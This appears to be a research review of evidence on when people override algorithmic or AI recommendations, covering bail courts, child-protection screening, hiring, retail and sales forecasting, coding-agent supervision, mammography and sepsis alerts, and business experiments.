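- The *skilling effect* compares an officer who has just lost the software after a year with one who never had it.

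Suppose the software immediately raises accuracy by five percentage points, but a year of habituation lowers it by eight. A one-day experiment would show a gain of five points, even though accuracy after a year would be three points lower than before the software was introduced. If the officer also decides worse without the software than a colleague who never had it, her power to override it has weakened, because it depends on her own judgment.

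In a common design, each person receives AI assistance on a random selection of cases and works without it on the rest. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the results, because someone who has used the software for months no longer decides like someone who has never used it, even when it is switched off. They propose assigning some people to use it throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. They provide a method and simulations but do not measure how large these effects are in practice.

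### How close the tasks come to strategic decisions

About 85% of the results in the 2024 review came from choices among fixed options. Researchers could score every choice, the cases did not change in response to participants' judgments, and a mistake cost participants a few dollars at most. None of these conditions holds when a government decides whether to close a strait, so the review's averages cannot serve as estimates for such decisions.

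Some of the findings may still apply to strategic decisions. The one about feedback is discouraging, because strategic decisions rarely provide prompt, clear feedback. The studies without it may therefore be the closer guide, particularly if the AI also writes fluent explanations. The contrast between deciding and creating offers some hope, since strategy involves drafting options as well as choosing between them, and AI may be more useful for the drafting.

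Strategic decisions also need a standard of success other than synergy, because a government often can't know whether its officials or its AI are better at judging a rare crisis. If the organisers of the hotel task hadn't known which was better and had chosen between people and the AI by tossing a coin, their expected accuracy would have been 64%, the average of 55% for people and 73% for the AI. The combination scored 69%, so it would have been a better choice than the coin toss, even though it did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that many of the experiments used a single measure of overall accuracy, which can't show whether people prevented rare but very harmful errors.

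## Override records from courts, child protection, hiring, retail and AI agents

Courts, public agencies and companies can easily count how often their staff overrule a machine, but it is much harder to tell whether the staff were right, because they usually see only the outcome of the option the staff chose.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If she releases someone the software would have detained, the court eventually learns whether that person came back for trial and stayed out of trouble. If she detains someone the software would have released, the court can't learn how that person would have behaved at home. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. A judge who learns only from the mistakes she can see may become harsher over time, because she sees her mistaken releases but not her needless detentions.

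Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, explain that detained defendants might have behaved differently from released defendants with the same risk score, because the judge may have detained them for something the score leaves out. Assuming that the two groups would have behaved alike rules out the judge's private information, which is what the evaluator wants to detect. But without any assumption about how the detained defendants would have behaved, the evaluator learns little about how judges compare with the software. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges and calculated that, without such an assumption, anywhere from 0% to 98% of them could be doing worse than the software.

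Evaluators can fill much of this gap because many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, one judge releases 80%, and 14% of those released miss court or get arrested again. Another judge releases 90%, and the figure is 16%. If the trend continues, it would be about 18% for a judge who released everyone. That estimate includes the people whom other judges detained, so the evaluator can use it to estimate what would happen if the software released the whole group. The method assumes that the trend continues, which is fairly safe when some judges already release nearly everyone in the group.

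Researchers can also randomise whether the judge sees the advice, so that the cases with and without it contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released. Suppose each set has 1,000 defendants and this number is equal in both. Without advice, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 150 reoffend. With advice, she releases 690, of whom 140 reoffend. In both sets, 550 people are released and do not reoffend, so she must also detain the same number who would not have reoffended. The advice has therefore prevented ten mistakes, although the total number of mistakes in each set remains unknown.

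### Bail judges

Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where software gave each defendant risk scores from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention. Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of 37,855 cases. They rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

A judge might override the software only because she is more lenient than its designers, which reflects her values rather than her skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the software at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested if the court had released the 85% with the lowest scores. On average, the rate of missed court dates and arrests was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than under the software.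 About 90% of judges did worse than the software, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance.

The other 10% did better than the software. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so a supervisor could not have found them by counting overrides. They also had similar politics and experience, although a smaller share had worked in law enforcement.

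The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the software lacked. Every judge received a report on the defendant that included facts the software ignored, such as homelessness or a court officer's warning that the defendant might threaten a witness. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the software. The better judges outperformed this model, which suggests that the extra information helped them. The weaker judges did worse than the model, so using the extra information apparently made their decisions worse. The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and too little to the officers' warnings, which predict more. They also detained more low-risk people after another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, with no detectable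 effect on misconduct.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced more favourable evidence about the judge's decisions, but not about the tool's recommendations. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which the tool recommended either cash bail, which a defendant must deposit to go free, or release on a signature. The judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases.

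The judge's decisions differed from the AI recommendation in 24.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 30.1% when the judge did not. On balance, seeing the recommendation changed only about one decision in eighteen, so most of the apparent compliance was agreement that would have occurred anyway.

Seeing the advice had no significant effect on the share of mistaken decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the tool alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. They found the judge's unaided decisions preferable if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. Below that ratio, the evidence is inconclusive. Llama 3, a language model now well out of date, also did worse than the judge. These are interim results from one county.

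The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge working without it imposed cash bail in 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool at its own, stricter threshold, whereas Angelova and colleagues adjusted the threshold to match each judge. A tool can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still make worse decisions if its designers set the wrong threshold. The Dane County judge may also have belonged to the skilled minority.

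### Overrides that serve other goals

By law, bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges may also consider what punishment a crime deserves, so an override can be a poor prediction and still a defensible sentence. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the use of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia, where the legislature wanted fewer low-risk offenders to go to prison. They relied on the tool's introduction and its cut-off points because nobody had randomised the scores.

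Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but Stevenson and Doleac detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment all predicted that the judges would be more lenient than the tool recommended, while Black defendants received harsher sentences than it recommended. The leniency may reflect a view about what people deserve, and the racial difference may reflect bias.

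Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. But the simulation gives people in prison the reoffending rate of released people with the same score, so its results are reliable only if judges know nothing that the score leaves out. In an earlier draft, they reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, whereas automation bias that grew with familiarity would have led judges to use them more.

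Judges may also accept advice because it protects them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a natural experiment on bail, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably because a judge who followed the advice is easier to defend if a released defendant commits a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal. Misconduct hardly changed. The higher acceptance rate in those few weeks probably reflected fear of blame more than trust in the software.

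### Child protection

Child-protection agencies receive more reports than they can investigate, so staff must choose which families to visit. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home is high enough, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

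The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong inputs to the tool, making some displayed scores too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Workers skipped 34% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 43% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were somewhat better than chance at spotting false alarms, but they still investigated most of them.

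Workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the families investigated, the agency provided services to more than half in the first group and 15% in the second. The comparison of services matters because it doesn't treat the tool's own score as the right answer.

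This success is unusual, since people find it hard to notice what a machine has failed to flag. But every case reached these workers as a call about a particular child, so they had other information even when the score was low. They could also look up the original records, which were still correct, and they had learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and the fault didn't affect cases at random, so the study can't isolate the cause of the workers' success.

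*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted, mainly from past records, whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The score did not reflect the new allegation. It came with no recommendation, so strictly speaking workers had nothing to override. They consulted it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

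Children in families with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families, which avoids part of the missing-outcome problem.

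When the teams had the score, they chose different families to investigate, but not more families overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. With the score, the children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, and the teams' notes mentioned siblings, custody and changes in the family's circumstances more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score made it easier for workers to piece together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

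Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together did better than either would have done alone. Their evidence is stronger for the comparison with people alone, because they compared teams with and without the score directly. The law did not allow the tool to decide by itself, so they had to estimate how it would have performed. Under assumptions that favoured the tool, teams with the score still did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the overall conclusion is likely but unproven.

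A second randomised study, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), evaluated a score given to supervisors in Northampton County, using 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors with the score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The Colorado teams had not favoured children with high scores, and later reports about them did not fall detectably. A score can evidently help both people who follow it closely and people who mainly use it to direct their attention.

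### Hiring, stock and sales forecasts

Employers also face the missing-outcome problem, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have done the job. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that began using a test to hire for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Employees hired after the companies introduced the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers who made more of these exceptions made worse hires, which Angelova and colleagues cite as a sign that discretion may reduce accuracy.

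Some green applicants whom managers first passed over were hired later, which supplies some of the missing outcomes. They tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them. The study's main measure was how long people stayed, not how well they worked, so managers may have been looking for something it doesn't capture. But if managers had been using good private information about who would stay, more exceptions should have gone with longer stays. They went with shorter ones, so the override rate itself was informative here, unlike in the bail courts.

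A retailer can test whether overrides help by following its merchants' decisions for some products and the software's for others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) did this with a car parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, though they helped with products whose sales were still growing and hurt with mature ones. This is roughly what one would expect if merchants knew something about new products that was not yet in the sales history, but had little to add once years of data had accumulated.

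Sales forecasts have no missing outcomes, so a company that keeps both the software's forecast and the planner's adjusted one can compare each with actual sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) made this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments helped more than upward ones, which were prone to optimism.

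A planner usually needs a reason, such as a promotion that the software doesn't know about, to make a large change. Small changes look more like tinkering. Experiments on algorithm aversion have found that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can adjust it slightly, but these slight adjustments may be the ones based on the least information.

### Private information or only confidence

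None of these studies measured people's confidence, so confidence without knowledge has to be inferred from overrides that made outcomes worse. It is easier to establish what information people could have had that the system lacked.

| People | What they had that the machine lacked | Result of using their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic bail judges | Charge details, housing, officers' warnings | Better for about 10% of judges, worse for 90% |
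| Allegheny hotline workers | The call itself and correct records | Caught many scores that were too low, fewer that were too high |
| Colorado teams | The new allegation | Probably better than the score alone |
| Hiring managers | Impressions of applicants | Worse |
| Car-parts merchants | Probably knowledge of newer products | Better for growing products, worse for mature ones |
| Sales planners | Sometimes news of promotions or lost customers | Better for large changes, often worse for small ones |

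Wherever people clearly improved on the machine, they had, or plausibly had, a source of information that it lacked. But such a source didn't always help. The bail judges all received the same kind of report, and the extra facts in it helped a few of them and misled most. For example, the software doesn't use a defendant's out-of-state address. Detaining someone because of it can sound sensible, but the address doesn't predict much.

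The hotline workers had direct evidence about the matter they were deciding, such as a caller's description of a child's injuries, whereas an address or an impression from an interview is at best a clue to future behaviour. The workers could also check the machine's inputs against the records. This suggests that extra information should justify an override only if it bears directly on the decision or past cases show that it predicts the outcome.

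### AI agents: from approval to supervision

A programmer can require an AI coding agent to ask before each action, or let it work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

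With experience, people moved from something like approval to something like a veto. The rise in interruptions is evidence against the idea that they had simply stopped paying attention. But part of the rise could have come from people switching off permission requests, because they then had to interrupt the agent to stop it instead of refusing permission. People who stay with a product for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

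The agent also initiated some checks itself. On the most complex tasks, it paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These pauses help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is wrong and has no sign of it, which is when a human check is most valuable.

The logs don't record whether an interruption was justified. Like the bail records, they are missing outcomes, because an interrupted agent never finishes what it was doing. Unlike a court, a company could copy the state of a task at the moment of interruption and let the agent continue in an isolated test environment. Agents don't behave identically every time, so the company would need several runs per case to estimate how many interruptions prevented a mistake and how many stopped good work. It could also check a sample of uninterrupted sessions to estimate how many mistakes users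 let through.

### What routine overrides can teach about rare ones

Identifying a person whose overrides deserve trust takes a lot of data. Judges in the bail study had about 600 cases each on average. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the software, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to say reliably which ones did. A government that has faced four naval crises cannot identify its best decision-makers this way, and a minister's reputation for having once been right to overrule the experts is very weak evidence that the minister's overrides deserve trust.

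The reasons for an override can be examined even when the outcome takes years to emerge. An official who rejects a recommendation could have to name a fact that the system lacked, which a colleague could check the same afternoon. At the warning centre, an officer could cite "the harbour pilot has just spoken to the captain" but not "I don't like the look of it". The weaker bail judges could also have named facts, so somebody must check whether facts of that kind have been informative in the past. Thousands of ordinary ships can provide some of that evidence, but it will be less reliable against an opponent who knows what the officers look for and arranges to show them something else.

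Missing outcomes can also make officials harsher, as they can with bail judges. Everyone can see the mistake when officials leave the strait open and a cable is cut, but a needless closure looks like a success when no attack follows. Researchers can estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, because other judges release similar defendants. A government has no similar strait left open for comparison, so it may well learn to close this one too readily.

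## Hospital studies in which AI watches and clinicians respond

Medicine is the best-tested case of AI that watches while people respond, because hospitals see enough patients to test AI in randomized trials and can often learn what happened after a clinician ignored it. For example, a cancer that a radiologist misses usually keeps growing until someone finds it.

### One reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram and recall a woman for further tests if they suspect cancer. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need both readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the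 procedure with AI:

1. The AI gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads scans that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. Radiologists see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they can also turn on marks around suspicious areas, but their instructions are to read the scan first.
4. The AI flags about the top 1% of scans as extra-high risk. Radiologists should recall these women unless the finding is obviously false.

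This resembles learning to defer, except that a person still reads every scan. Only 7% of scans scored 10, so the number of readings fell by 44%.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

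The trial mainly measured *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so the trial showed that reading with AI was not much worse than double reading, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

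Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI. This difference is statistically significant but harder to interpret, because radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening while only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive early cancers, which is evidence against the second possibility. Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in this way, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

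Radiologists often overrode the AI, recalling only 39% of the women whose scans it had flagged as extra-high risk, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that radiologists need the final say. The overrides probably helped keep false alarms level, but the 39% figure alone doesn't show how many of the rejected flags were cancers.

The designers showed radiologists the score first to influence their judgment. Cancer is common among high-scoring scans and rare among low-scoring ones, so a radiologist who knows this should need less evidence to suspect cancer when the score is high and more when it is low. This is dangerous when the AI gives a cancer a low score, because only one person reads the scan and she expects it to be healthy.

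Better AI may not remove that danger. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%, so more than half of those scans would still go to a single reader. The upgrade seems to have helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding, though some of the interval cancers may not have been visible at screening.

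### A prompt after the reader has decided

In Germany's PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every scan, but the timing of the AI's result depended on what it found. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The AI labelled 57% of scans "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing until a radiologist had judged the scan clear, then displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

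Radiologists saw 2,233 of these prompts and changed their minds after 1,077. They then recalled 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer. They rejected the other 1,156 prompts (52%). Eisemann and colleagues could not yet tell whether those rejections spared women needless tests or missed more cancers, and planned to follow the women for two to three years.

Radiologists also overrode the AI by recalling 1,905 women whose scans it had labelled normal, and found 20 cancers. About 1% of these recalls were correct, compared with 38% of recalls after an accepted prompt. Radiologists recalled about 94 healthy women for each cancer found, so by the override condition, these recalls were worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. That view is defensible, since a recall usually means anxiety and more imaging, whereas a missed cancer can be fatal. But Eisemann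 and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the normal-labelled scans, the gain in detection would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI.

The 17.6% gain rests on weaker evidence than MASAI's results. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each scan, and they could see the "normal" labels before choosing. Some used it to read the scans labeled normal and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The detection rates per thousand women were 6.4 in the AI group and 6.0 in the comparison group before statistical correction, and 6.7 and 5.7 after. The corrected result held up under several checks, but the company that makes the software employed some of the researchers.

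In both MASAI and PRAIM, the AI can influence radiologists before they finish reading a scan. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a scan to a consensus meeting even if neither had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this did better than ordinary double reading. This approach keeps the radiologists' first judgments separate from the AI's, but saves no reading time.

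### Alerts for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hospital software can search patients' records for early signs and alert staff, who decide whether to test and treat. The evidence on these alerts is more mixed than for breast screening, partly because doctors disagree about when sepsis begins.

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a large supplier of medical-record software. When researchers checked its first version against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's own results differed because the company had defined sepsis differently, relying on billing codes.

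The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* reports on a later study, in which the model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, and the model can use that order as a warning sign. She may mistake the resulting alert for a second opinion, although it is based on her own suspicion and adds almost no new evidence. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

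Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found it better than the first. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so one hospital's setting could work badly in another.

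Even this study could not fully separate the model's accuracy from the staff's behaviour. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. It therefore missed untreated sepsis, and an alert could be counted as correct because it had prompted a doctor to treat the patient. This effect was probably small, since Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced.

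Johns Hopkins researchers developed a rival system, TREWS, with continuing advice from nurses and doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those, so they rejected most of the alerts they evaluated. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours.

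In that comparison, patients had better survival when clinicians responded promptly. This doesn't show that the alerts improved survival, because all these patients had alerts and nobody randomised how fast clinicians responded. Clinicians may respond sooner on well-staffed wards, or to patients whose symptoms are easier to recognise and treat.

The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia provides stronger evidence that alerts can save lives. According to NEJM Clinician, 45 wards with about 60,000 patients introduced alerts at different, randomly chosen times. The alerts, which used no machine learning, went to the nurse and physician whenever a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by about 15% in the trial's adjusted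 analysis. The trial also recorded more kidney-replacement treatment and more *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can cause.

A very simple rule therefore helped when staff had training and the hospital expected them to respond. Machine learning may do better, but there is less evidence for it from randomised trials. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports a trial at one Thai hospital in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it.

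### How many overrides are appropriate

Researchers have also asked experts to review overrides of prescribing alerts. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules, such as warning when a patient is allergic to a drug. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts in outpatient care, and Nanji and other colleagues (2018) did the same for hospital inpatients. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) examined 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care.

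| Alerts | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, all types | 53% | 53% |
| Outpatients, allergies | 77% | 92% |
| Outpatients, kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Inpatients | 73% | About 60% |
| Intensive care | Only overrides studied | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts equally often, but reviewers approved of nearly all the allergy overrides and few of the kidney overrides. Many recorded allergies are old or mild, and the doctor may know that the patient has taken the drug safely before. Kidney alerts recommend a different drug or dose for patients whose kidneys clear drugs slowly, and a busy doctor is less likely to know of a good reason to override them. Trying to reduce all overrides would mostly annoy doctors about allergies. A hospital would do more good by removing the unhelpful allergy alerts and finding out why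 doctors dismiss the kidney alerts.

Reviewers called an override "appropriate" if they agreed with the decision, regardless of how the patient did. The intensive-care study also measured harm, and found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The reviewers' judgments were therefore related to patients' safety, at least in that hospital.

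### What radiologists do when they disagree with AI

Whether people override an AI depends on how they weigh its predictions against their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiment, 180 radiologists estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. The experimenters varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use.

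The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, although seeing the clinical history did. With the AI's predictions, they improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of average improvement to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and, as in the model by Amin and colleagues, they double-counted the evidence the two shared because both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that as long as people make these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

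This seems to conflict with MASAI, where radiologists with AI found more cancers. But those radiologists worked within a broader arrangement that included a second reader for high-risk scans and marks on specific places in the image. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot, but can do much less with an AI's estimate that pneumonia is 40% likely.

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a field study of radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, who used AI to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. In all three departments, the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first impression and came without an explanation, which left radiologists less certain.

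Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgments. They spent time working out what the AI might have responded to and comparing it with what they knew. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the AI's results had little influence on their decisions. All three departments had a person in charge and an AI giving advice, so a regulator using a checklist could hardly have told them apart. The fieldwork did not measure whose diagnoses were more accurate. The extra work also takes time that a department may not have.

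### Skill after the AI is switched off

A clinician can correct an AI only if she can still do the task herself. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight them on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a system in late 2021. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 procedures.

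| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less attentive without it. If so, these doctors would also be worse at noticing a growth that the AI did not highlight.

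But nobody randomised when AI arrived, and other things changed. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, 74% more than before, so doctors may have been more hurried. The last row of the table shows that doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, although randomised trials generally find that AI raises detection. Something besides lost skill, such as healthier patients or heavier workloads, therefore probably caused part of the decline. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, so the doctors may have relied on the AI's highlight, which was sometimes missing.

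The study gives reason to test for loss of skill but doesn't prove it. Results with AI can't show whether unaided skill has declined. In MASAI, the gain in cancer detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the AI. Their unaided reading could have got worse in the same period without affecting those figures.

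### When nobody learns the truth afterwards

The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers because women returned with symptoms and a national system recorded the diagnoses. A tumour also doesn't react to a radiologist's decision. A coastal warning centre has neither advantage when it judges a foreign ship's intentions, so the hospital percentages can't be applied to it.

The centre could borrow a design from PRAIM and keep an amber flag hidden until an officer had marked the ship as harmless, then ask her to look again. Its managers could compare this design with ordinary flags on the thousands of ships whose purpose later becomes clear. Delaying the flag would be acceptable only if the officer reviews every ship in time. PRAIM's radiologists read every scan, but an officer watching forty tracks may never review the ship with the hidden flag.

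The sepsis studies suggest checking what the software learns from. If it uses data on where officers send patrol boats, its warnings may repeat the officers' suspicions, as Epic's first model seems to have done with doctors' orders. Engineers can look for such inputs without knowing whether any past warning was right. The centre's records also need checking, because if they list a ship as hostile only when officers boarded it and found something, every hostile ship that nobody boarded counts as harmless, much as untreated patients were missing from the sepsis figures.

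Without later confirmation, evaluators usually have to rely on expert opinion. Agarwal and colleagues used a panel of specialists to decide what each X-ray showed. A government could similarly ask several analysts to review an old crisis without telling them what the AI or the minister had concluded. Their agreement would be useful evidence, though weaker if they all used the same reports.

Retained skill is easier to measure, because an exercise can have a known answer even when a real crisis doesn't. The centre could test its officers on planted cases before introducing the software, and then regularly with the software switched off. If the Polish centres had done this with a fixed set of recorded colonoscopies, they could have ruled out differences between patients as an explanation. Ministers face such decisions only a few times in a career, so they may have little practised skill to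 lose. An exercise would mainly show whether they can form their own judgment at all.

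## Experiments on business strategy, investment and forecasting

Business decisions resemble a government's decision about a strait more than reading a mammogram does, because customers and rivals react to them and managers seldom face the same decision twice. Some are still easy to score, since a share price or a fundraising total is known within weeks. When researchers couldn't wait for an outcome, they asked experts to grade the decision, so part of this evidence shows whether a plan looked good to experts rather than whether it worked.

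### The same advice with an AI label

Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, presented 150 senior executives with a hypothetical investment in research and development. The researchers kept the advice the same and varied whether they attributed it to an AI system. The label affected what the executives chose and skewed their expectations of the outcome.

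Keding and Meissner call this overreliance. The label clearly influenced the executives, but the investment was hypothetical and had no outcome, so the experiment can't show that the executives trusted the AI too much.

In a companion experiment, the same researchers told 140 American senior executives that an AI system had recommended investing in a new technology. CIO Dive reports that the executives made different decisions despite receiving identical advice.

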